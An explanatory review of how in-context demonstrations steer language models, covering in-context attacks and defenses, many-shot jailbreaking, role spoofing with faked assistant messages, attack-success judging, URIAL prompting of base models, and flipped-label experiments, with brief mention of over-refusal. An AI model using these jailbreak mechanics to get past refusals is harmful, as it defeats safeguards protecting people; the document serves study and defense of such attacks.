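# Harmful and protective in-context demonstrations: how examples in a prompt steer aligned language models

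## What are in-context demonstrations, and how can they steer a model?

An in-context demonstration, or shot, is an example of a request and a response to it, included in a language model's prompt. A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next after any stretch of text, and the prompt is the text it starts from. Developers include demonstrations because a handful of them will often get a model to do a task that it would otherwise do badly or in the wrong form. Demonstrations do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

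Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A prompt can include harmful demonstrations, in which an assistant complies with such requests, or protective demonstrations, in which it refuses them. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the use of harmful demonstrations an in-context attack (ICA) and the use of protective ones an in-context defense (ICD), and reports that both affected models' responses.

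### One sequence of text

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from a company that hosts open models, the software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, then turns the list into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input for the model. The common roles are system, for directives on how the model should act; user, for what the person types; and assistant, for the model's replies. Special tokens mark where each message starts and whose it is. The software usually ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

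The markers get their meaning from training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models, both built on Mistral 7B, that use different markers and would perform far worse with each other's. Mistral 7B is a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model that receives a question may answer it or add more questions, since both happen in ordinary writing. An aligned model has had further training to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

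Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that this further training treats the roles differently. System text is authoritative, and in training it contains no instructions to do something bad. User text comes from outside and may contain anything, including harmful requests and typos. Training optimizes the assistant text, which therefore usually shows the model behaving as its developers want. As a result, an aligned model has had little training on conversations in which the earlier assistant messages are bad.

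A base model gets a lot of practice at continuing patterns because its training text is full of them. In a glossary that pairs words with their translations, for example, the model must use the earlier lines to predict the next one well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a base model acquires a broad set of pattern-recognition abilities this way, then uses them when it responds to a prompt.

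### Learning without training

In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains three comments on films, each followed by a one-word response: "The plot went nowhere" (negative), "I laughed from start to finish" (positive) and "Two hours I will never get back" (negative). If the prompt then ends with a fourth comment, "I would watch it again tomorrow", a capable model will very probably write "positive", even though the prompt contains no instruction to judge the mood of a comment or to answer with a single lower-case word.

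Brown and colleagues measured how much such examples help. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with an instruction only (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot, and 71.2% few-shot. The gap between the conditions often widened as models grew, so larger models seem to make better use of their prompts. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of examples or more.

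"Learning" may be too strong a word for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a deployed model's parameters stay frozen, and interprets in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, and performance barely dropped across 12 models and a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. In the film example, that would mean shuffling "positive" and "negative" among the three comments and still getting a sensible answer to the fourth. The examples still conveyed the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. This suggests that a demonstration often points out a task the model can already do.

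This matters for refusals because an aligned model can already refuse a harmful request and, very often, can also produce the answer it is supposed to withhold. Examples would only have to make one of these responses more likely, without teaching the model either. The parallel is loose, though, because a wrong label on a film comment is noise, whereas a response that complies with a harmful request is the behavior the example demonstrates.

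Researchers still disagree about why in-context demonstrations work. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several rival interpretations. In one, the model uses Bayesian inference to work out from the examples what kind of text it is dealing with. Another likens the computation inside the model to a few steps of ordinary training. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether their model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognized ones it had already learned.

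### Showing cases and stating rules

A demonstration shows a case that someone has already decided, and the model must infer the rule that an instruction would state directly. Demonstrations can clarify an ambiguous instruction. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a careful reader may not be sure which columns to include. One sample table would settle that. But a demonstration doesn't settle how broad the rule is. Three refusals of requests about weapons could illustrate a rule against helping people hurt each other, a rule against discussing weapons, or a rule against answering questions at all.

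OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, uses both methods together. One of its rules is that the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. A case follows. A developer has set up an assistant for a recipe app, a user asks for the latest sports news, and the approved reply steers the user back to cooking. The developer never mentioned sport; the case shows how far the spirit of the instruction goes. (OpenAI trains its models toward the principles in this document, so the cases in it are not in-context demonstrations, but they do the same sort of explanatory work.)

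OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages (which, in the Spec's usage, come from OpenAI), developer messages and user messages. Earlier assistant messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. A demonstration that appears as an earlier assistant message therefore has no authority either, but it can still steer the model because it changes which continuation is probable, without giving an order that a higher rule could overrule. Under the Spec, the assistant should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. That would cover this case if models always complied, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision to the Spec on August 18, 2026, and none of the changes they list concerns message roles.

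### Who can put examples in a prompt

An application's developer has the most control over the prompt. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, and says that these may include "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. Such messages have a legitimate use, since they are the obvious way to supply demonstrations. A user of a finished product normally controls only the user messages, but can write or paste an invented exchange into one of them. The developer and the user may also be the same person, since anyone who pays for programming access to a model is a developer, and the model cannot determine whether a separate user exists.

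Retrieved text is a third way for demonstrations to enter a prompt. When an assistant opens a web page or reads a file for someone, whoever wrote the contents has written part of the prompt. OpenAI directs its models to treat such material as information and to ignore any instructions in it unless someone with authority has said otherwise, but a list of examples may not contain any instructions.

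If a developer has written the assistant messages, a model cannot tell from the markers that the exchange never took place, because a real conversation with the same words would produce the same tokens. It could only tell from the content, if that were unlike anything the model would write. When the invented exchange is inside a user message or a web page, the true markers do show where the text came from, but models do not rely on the markers alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two cues a model might use to identify the speaker, the style and meaning of a message and the tokens around it, and reports that imitating both together generally fools models.

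*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why an invented exchange can have the effect of a real one. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that identify a role from a model's internal activity at each token. The probes were run on a conversation about growing tomatoes with correct role markers, with no markers, and with everything marked as the user's. Text that sounded like an assistant produced an assistant-like internal state even without the marker, and when style and marker disagreed, the internal state followed the style. This demonstration used only one conversation, and probes show what information is present in a model without proving that the model acts on it.

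### How researchers measure the effect

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers according to a specified judge. The choice of judge matters as much as the percentage. The simplest method is string matching, where a program searches each response for common refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This overcounts successes when the model refuses in unusual words or replies with nonsense. It undercounts them when the model apologizes but then gives the harmful answer, because the program counts that response as a refusal.

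A model judge is a second language model that reads the request and the response and decides whether the response is harmful. It catches more than string matching does, but it also makes mistakes. Wei and colleagues used both methods on one of their request sets and had people settle the cases where the two disagreed. Ackerman and Panickssery used two commercial models as judges. They asked the judges for verdicts on single responses and also asked which of two responses was more appropriate. They presented each pair twice, with the order reversed, to guard against a judge favoring whichever response came first.

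Then there are the requests. AdvBench is a set of about 500 harmful requests; HarmBench is a later one that also includes requests for copyrighted text and requests that depend on accompanying context. The choice between them can matter a good deal before anyone has attacked anything. With no demonstrations in the prompt, Wei and colleagues recorded these rates for the four models they tested, all of them from 2023 or thereabouts:

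| Model | AdvBench, no attack | HarmBench, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1% | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen-7B | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 11% |

The judging also differed. The HarmBench tests used that benchmark's own model judge, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the requests. Even with the same judge, a success rate on one set wouldn't predict the rate on the other. A fair comparison between conditions uses the same set and the same judge.

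Attack success rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so over-refusal needs a separate test, such as OR-Bench. Ackerman and Panickssery took 400 requests from OR-Bench, 200 that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous, and had a judge count the refusals in each group. Wei and colleagues instead checked their defense on general tests of language ability and conversation. Those tests would show whether the model had become worse at ordinary work, but they are poor at detecting over-refusal, such as refusing to tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous.

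Finally, one can measure a shift without waiting for the model to give way. The negative log-likelihood of a response says how improbable the model finds it. For a prompt x and a response of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the average per token is

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given everything before it. Lower means more probable. If the logarithms are natural ones, an average of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% per token, and an average of 0.7 to about 50%. Researchers take a fixed harmful response, add demonstrations and watch the number fall, often well before the model would produce such a response by itself. This makes the measure sensitive, and it suits studies of many-shot attacks, which are in-context attacks with dozens to hundreds of demonstrations. It has two drawbacks. It needs access to the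 model's probabilities, and it concerns one particular wording, so a falling value does not say when refusals will actually fail. Ackerman and Panickssery had to estimate that point by comparing the values with judged responses, and put it at around 1.0 for one of their data sets.

### Are the two uses symmetrical?

Harmful and protective demonstrations have the same form and may even contain the same request, differing only in the response. They may still differ in strength. Strength here has several aspects, and the kind of demonstration that is stronger in one may not be stronger in the others.

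Wei and colleagues used one or two refusals for defense and up to twenty harmful examples for attack. These counts are not a fair comparison of defense and attack, because an aligned model already refuses most harmful requests. Protective demonstrations reinforce this trained prior, which is how the model would answer with no examples in the prompt, while harmful ones push against it.

Demonstrations have reach if examples on one subject change the model's answers on another. Reach matters far more to a developer, who has to guard against requests nobody has thought of yet, than to an attacker, who usually knows what to ask and can choose examples on that subject.

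The position of examples in the prompt may also matter. The developer's examples normally come at the start of the conversation, and the user's text comes later, closer to the model's reply. This order favors an attacker writing as the user if models give more weight to recent text, but it favors the developer if the start of a prompt shapes how the model treats the rest.

An attacker's demonstrations affect only the attacker's own conversation, whereas a developer's protective demonstrations go into every conversation. In the great majority of these, nobody intends any harm, but the demonstrations still take up space in the prompt, add computing time, and may lead the model to refuse questions it should answer.

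## Can examples alone make a base model behave like an assistant?

A base model makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers usually fix this with alignment training, which means fine-tuning the model on sample conversations, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights toward responses that people prefer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to get the same result with a prompt. They placed a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before each question, and some base models then matched the official tuned versions in their own tests. Later tests gave less favorable results. The models in all these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are dated, but the experiments are still relevant to what examples can and can't do.

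### What URIAL puts in the prompt

Lin and colleagues call their method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". The prompt opens with a preamble they adapted from the one Meta supplies with its Llama-2 chat models. It introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant and sets rules for the assistant, which should give helpful, honest and well-organized answers, must not produce harmful or false content, and may decline controversial requests.

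Three demonstrations follow. In one, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. In another, a detective needs a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the last, someone wants to torture a friend who stole money. The responses are written in the style of a commercial chatbot, with a greeting, a numbered list where one fits, and a friendly close. The response about the friend declines, expresses sympathy and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The real question comes last, in the same layout, and the base model continues from there.

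To see whether the style of the examples mattered, Lin and colleagues also tried plain question-and-answer pairs with no special style, and pairs that a search program picked from 800,000 because they resembled the question. They tested everything on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the responses to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the responses to the harmful ones for safety.

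| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama-2-7B, official chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
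| Mistral-7B, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.52 | 5.00 | 4.62 |
| Mistral-7B, official tuned version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with 1 example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B, official chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

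With URIAL, Mistral-7B scored higher than its official tuned version on every rating. People who compared the two on 100 requests called 71.1% of the pairs a tie, preferred URIAL in 20.0%, and preferred the tuned model in 8.9%. Using a different set of three examples changed the score only from 4.63 to 4.64, so the result didn't depend on one lucky choice of examples.

The prompts with one, three and eight examples were 543, 1,011 and 2,026 tokens long. The extra length helped little. For Llama-2-7B, the average rating rose slightly from three to eight examples, but only because safety rose, while the other five ratings all fell. Lin and colleagues recommended three examples.

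### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues had reason to expect that such a short text might be enough. They had compared base and aligned models one token at a time. An aligned model answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. They counted the position as unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

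Over 1,000 questions, the base and aligned 7B versions of Llama-2 had the same top token at 77.7% of positions, and the aligned model's top token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of positions shifted, meaning that the aligned model's top token was outside the base model's top three. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank quickly. Shifted words were often openers and connectives such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", while words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. Given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could complete a factual answer fluently by itself.

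They took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after they fine-tuned LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on only 1,000 examples and got a good assistant.

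The token counts are good evidence that the facts in an answer come from the base model, but weaker evidence that the rest is only style. Because the base model always received the aligned model's answer up to that point, the comparison doesn't show what the base model would have written on its own. If the aligned model begins with "I cannot", any competent text predictor will continue the refusal, and nearly all the later positions will count as unshifted, even though one early token determined whether the person got help. "Cannot" and "sorry" were among the frequently shifted tokens. Lin and colleagues class such words as stylistic, along with greetings, but whether to help someone with a crime is a matter of substance.

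Part of the shift may come from the prompts rather than from training. The aligned models received their own recommended preambles. In the comparison that Lin and colleagues illustrate, the aligned model's preamble included instructions to be safe, while the base model had only a bare template.

The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that its central terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", have no precise definition. Supporters variously argue that a few training examples, a few changed weights, or a prompt is enough, and it's unclear whether these are the same claim. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that results like URIAL's show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, which leaves open how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

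### Harder tests and second questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, took URIAL to MT-Bench, an established test with 80 challenging questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. They compared nine base models under URIAL with their official tuned versions, and the tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. On the opening question alone, URIAL won two, with Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It lost every time on the follow-up. Five of the pairs show the range:

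| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training matters less when the base model is strong. These results suggest the opposite, since GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B had the largest gaps. Better tuning may explain some of that. The examples may also have suited the older models better, because they were chosen before the newer models were available, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples vary from one base model to another.

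The weakness on follow-up questions arises at least partly because URIAL's demonstrations all end after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original demonstrations and added three two-turn examples in a separately labeled group, the score rose to 6.71, closing more than half of the gap to the tuned model's 7.73. Mistral-7B v0.2 gained less.

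Zhao and colleagues also tried simply adding examples, drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality requests and responses. They put up to about 50 in the prompt of Mistral-7B v0.2 and up to 250 in that of Llama-3.1-8B. First-turn scores improved until there were between 10 and 30 examples and then stayed flat, with Llama's drifting down after 100. As more of these single-turn examples were added, second-turn scores fell below those of the base model with no examples. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for Llama-3.1-8B and kept the best, which raised its first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more selected examples brought it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. They chose these examples by their scores on the test itself, which inflates the result somewhat. On another test, AlpacaEval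 2.0, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

Some of the improvement that seemed to come from the examples came from the decoding settings, which determine how software picks a token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures let it pick less probable ones. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. With a temperature of zero and a mild penalty, as in URIAL, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. At higher temperatures, the base model without examples did much worse, whereas the tuned model scored about the same under every setting.

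How much examples help depends on the test. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to GPT-4-Turbo's, with a correction for length. On this test, the same Mistral model won 2.9% of the time with no examples, 12.0% with one and 14.9% with ten. The settings don't explain the original result, because Lin and colleagues used similar settings for their base models without examples, and those models still scored far below URIAL.

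### Examples against fine-tuning on the same data

Official tuned models were trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on the same sets they had used as demonstrations. For Mistral-7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. Prompting is therefore a serious alternative to fine-tuning when there is little data.

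In the second turn of a conversation, however, fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved the answers, while putting the same examples in a prompt made them worse. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model something broader about being an assistant. The model followed the examples in the prompt more literally, including their length of one turn.

The models' token probabilities support this. On 25 sample responses, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each method moved Mistral-7B v0.2's predictions from those of the bare base model. With URIAL, the predictions differed considerably for the first few tokens and then hardly at all. After fine-tuning on as few as three examples, some difference remained throughout. Apparently the demonstrations set the direction of the response, and after that the text already written is the best guide to what comes next. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive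 In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) therefore uses the examples only for the first part of a response, which reduces computation and, according to the paper, improves the output.

### What the preamble, the format and the examples contribute

URIAL combines several parts, and its overall scores don't show the effect of each one. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) switched these parts on and off in the base versions of Llama-2, including the format, which is the layout that marks where a question or an answer begins. GPT-4o rated responses to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests on the same six scales as before.

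| In the prompt, besides the question | 7B average | 7B safety | 70B average | 70B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| Format | 2.60 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 1.74 |
| Preamble | 3.10 | 2.92 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| Format and preamble | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.81 | 4.43 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.17 | 4.73 | 4.99 |
| Format and examples | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.79 | 4.97 |
| Preamble and examples | 4.34 | 5.00 | 4.77 | 5.00 |
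| All three | 4.19 | 4.97 | 4.83 | 5.00 |

The examples have the largest effect. Every prompt with examples scored higher on average than every prompt without them, and the 7B model with examples outscored the 70B model without them. The format helps show a model that it should answer at all, but it adds almost nothing when the prompt has examples that show the same thing. The preamble alone is unreliable. With only the preamble, 161 of the 70B model's 200 responses were empty because the model began another query instead of answering.

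The preamble matters mainly for safety. In the 7B model, adding it to a prompt that had only examples raised the safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. Zhao and colleagues found that it made no clear difference to MT-Bench scores, which is consistent with this because MT-Bench doesn't test safety.

The content of the examples also matters, more than one might expect from Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt classification. Zhao and colleagues altered URIAL's demonstrations and measured Mistral-7B v0.2's first-turn score, which was 6.99 with the original examples and 6.52 with none. Pairing each question with another question's answer lowered the score to 5.04, and using answers from unrelated kinds of task lowered it to 4.13. With the answers alone, the model scored 6.94, so it evidently picks up what an answer looks like from the answers.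 Mismatched pairs are worse than no examples because they also show the model that an answer needn't fit its question.

The examples in the default URIAL prompt gave two base models an assistant's manner without making them better at following exact instructions. Huang and colleagues ran the prompt on IF-Eval, a test whose instructions a program can check. The 7B model averaged 20.6% with URIAL, 26.5% with only the task as its prompt and 41.5% in its official chat version. For the 70B model, the figures were 31.1%, 30.9% and 45.5%. On factual questions, the 70B base model got 42.2% right. URIAL lowered this to 34.3%, while chat training lowered it to 29.4%.

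### Newer base models

Follow-up work in 2025 produced mixed results. *RIDE* (2025), which restyles examples based on an analysis of what makes them effective, reports that the base Mistral-7B v0.1 beat its official tuned version on three data sets. The same pair had also favored the base model in 2023, and the tuned version was not a strong baseline. It scored 6.85 on MT-Bench, while Mistral's next tuned version scored 7.64.

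*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) is a better test because it uses newer base models and more than one language. In English, Llama 3.1 8B trailed its tuned version by an average of 0.76 points with three examples and 0.48 with twelve. EuroLLM, a multilingual model, slightly overtook its tuned version with twelve. In French, six examples worked best, and the best number also varied with model family and size. These results agree with Zhao and colleagues that a few more examples help and that a gap usually remains.

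These comparisons are hard to extend to the strongest systems. Zhao and colleagues could test the base version of GPT-4 only because OpenAI gave them access through a program for researchers. The gap may have changed in current models, since alignment training has changed.

### Do examples suffice for safety?

If three examples can give a base model an assistant's style, and refusing harmful requests is part of that style, three examples should be enough to make it refuse. URIAL's safety results seem to support this. Llama-2-70B's score rose from 1.50 to 4.96, close to the perfect score of its RLHF-trained version. But only one of the three examples involves a harmful request, and the preamble also forbids harmful content, so attributing the increase to the example of refusal would require further evidence.

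Some of that evidence counts against it. The version of URIAL with one example kept only the question about renewable energy, and Llama-2-70B still scored 4.88 for safety. Huang and colleagues got 4.43 from the format and preamble without examples, and 4.99 from examples without the preamble, so either the examples or the preamble is nearly enough for a model of this size. A large base model has presumably read plenty of text in which assistants and other responsible people decline harmful requests, and describing the role does much to make the model decline them too.

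Smaller models are a better test because they can adopt an assistant's style without becoming safe. With retrieved examples, Llama-2-7B learned to answer like an assistant but also answered harmful requests. It scored 3.98 for helpfulness, not far below URIAL's 4.22, but only 2.17 for safety, compared with URIAL's 4.29.

Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with GPT-4's. GPT-4's reply about the thieving friend was kind and sensible and discouraged revenge, but it did not explicitly refuse. In the 13B model, ratings for helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement rose slightly, while safety fell from 4.95 to 3.84. In the 7B model, safety fell from 4.97 to 3.50, and the number of responses with the worst possible rating rose from 0 to 32 out of 100. Adding one sentence of explicit refusal to GPT-4's reply recovered part of the loss, bringing safety to 4.36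 in the 13B model and 3.88 in the 7B model. The 70B model hardly changed.

This is what one would expect if the models were copying the shape of the response. A greeting or a numbered list suits almost any answer, so a few examples are enough to teach it, but a refusal suits only some requests. One refusal and two helpful answers give the model little information about which ones, so it must rely on distinctions it already makes. The 70B model was evidently better at that than the 7B. More examples can help. In one comparison in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, safety rose from 3.69 with three examples to 4.85 with twelve, against 4.93 for the tuned model.

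Even the near-perfect scores leave questions about safety open. An average over ordinary requests summarizes style fairly well, but for safety the exceptions matter, and 100 safe responses out of 100 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The harmful requests came from existing collections, and nobody had adapted them to get around URIAL. Neither study measured over-refusal, though Lin and colleagues give one example in URIAL's favor, in which the chat version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery and the base model with URIAL offered ten. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning doesn't cover safety, which they left for future work, and the URIAL prompt they print contains no refusals.

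Examples therefore teach a large base model safety as well as style when requests are straightforward, but they teach smaller models safety only if the wording is right. Adding protective demonstrations to an aligned model is different, because most of its refusals already come from training.

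## Can examples override what a model learned in training?

An in-context attack works only if the harmful demonstrations outweigh an aligned model's trained tendency to refuse. Researchers have studied a similar conflict in simple classification tasks by filling a prompt with examples whose labels contradict what the model learned in training, then checking whether its answers follow the examples or the training. These tests are easier to interpret than tests of refusal because every answer is clearly right or wrong.

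### Flipping the labels

Suppose a prompt contains restaurant reviews, each with the wrong label. "The soup was superb" is marked negative, and "Our waiter forgot us twice" is marked positive. The prompt ends with a new review, "Best meal I've had this year". A model that relies on its training will answer "positive", while one that follows the examples will answer "negative". Scoring uses the true labels, so a model that follows the examples perfectly scores 0%, one that ignores them keeps its usual score, and one that guesses scores about 50%. Real models misjudge some reviews, so one that is normally right 90% of the time scores 10% if it reverses every answer.

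Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test on up to six two-label tasks, including sentiment classification, hate speech detection and duplicate-question detection. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. They flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and averaged the scores across tasks.

| Model family | Weights | Accuracy with every label flipped |
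|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | Not clearly below chance at any size |
| InstructGPT | Undisclosed | text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% |
| Codex | Undisclosed | Well below chance for large models only |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | As low as 31% |
| Flan-PaLM (PaLM with instruction tuning) | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Not below chance at any size |

When the examples had wrong labels, small models mostly kept giving their usual answers, whereas large ones reversed many of theirs. The wrong labels could lower the GPT-3 models' accuracy to the level of guessing but no further, which means these models lost their prior without reversing it. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models grow, which surprised them because a larger model presumably has stronger priors to overcome.

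The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Lu and colleagues classed even the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 model as "small" because it behaved like the small ones, which makes the claim partly circular. OpenAI never published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers had to assume which were larger. One task was also an exception to the pattern. Flipped labels lowered every model's accuracy at separating subjective sentences from objective ones, including the smallest model's.

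### Labels with no prior meaning

A model might fail the flipped-label test because it can't learn a new rule from examples, or because it can learn one but its prior is too strong. To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". These words are unrelated to sentiment, so the model can learn what each label means only from the examples, and it has no conflicting prior to overcome.

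The new labels reduced accuracy very little in large models and much more in small ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. Numbers, letters and fruit names worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" in a large Codex model.

Almost every model did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The difference was greatest for medium-sized models and reached 74 percentage points for one InstructGPT model on a sentiment task. That model could evidently learn a new rule for labeling film reviews, but it couldn't apply one that contradicted the label meanings it had learned in training.

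### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks written as instructions. Lu and colleagues measured its effect by comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM. With unrelated labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points and nearly matched a PaLM model almost eight times its size. With flipped labels, every Flan-PaLM model relied more on its prior than the corresponding PaLM model did. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning rules from examples, but less likely to follow a rule that contradicted the usual meaning of a word.

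This seems to conflict with the InstructGPT result, because text-davinci-002 had also been trained further, yet it reversed its answers more than any PaLM model. Lu and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether the two families shared the same base models. The evidence for the effect of instruction tuning therefore comes from one model family, and the effect may depend on the kind of tuning.

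A different kind of tuning can reverse the effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, took Flan-PaLM models and trained them further on 22 data sets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols. The model had to work out each task from the examples. None of this training used flipped labels, but it still made the models much better at following them:

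| Flan-PaLM model | Average gain in following flipped labels |
|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 26.5 points |
| 62 billion weights | 33.7 points |
| 540 billion weights | 34.0 points |

In this study, the researchers flipped the labels of both the examples and the test items, so a higher score means the model followed the examples more often. Symbol tuning brought the models back to about the level of the original PaLM models or slightly above, but their average score was still not significantly better than guessing. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on only some of the tasks. The prompts had four examples per label instead of 16, which may explain part of the weak result.

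After the tuning, the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and meaningful labels fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the largest model's rose from 82.2% to 84.4%. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that a small model may overfit to the symbols and lose some of its prior knowledge. Their results still show that how readily a model follows examples that contradict its prior knowledge depends on how developers train it, as well as on its size.

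### How much do correct labels matter?

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels barely hurt performance. In their tests with 16 examples, random labels lowered almost every model's scores by between 0 and 5 points. When they made every label wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks but still did better than with no examples. Min and colleagues inferred that a model may ignore the rule in the examples and rely on its prior.

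Part of the conflict disappears because random labels in a two-label task are correct about half the time, so they neither teach a new rule nor consistently contradict the old one. The models also differed. Only one model that Min and colleagues tested, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and Lu and colleagues also found it unable to reverse its prior. Min and colleagues acknowledge that averages hide some large effects, including a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial sentiment.

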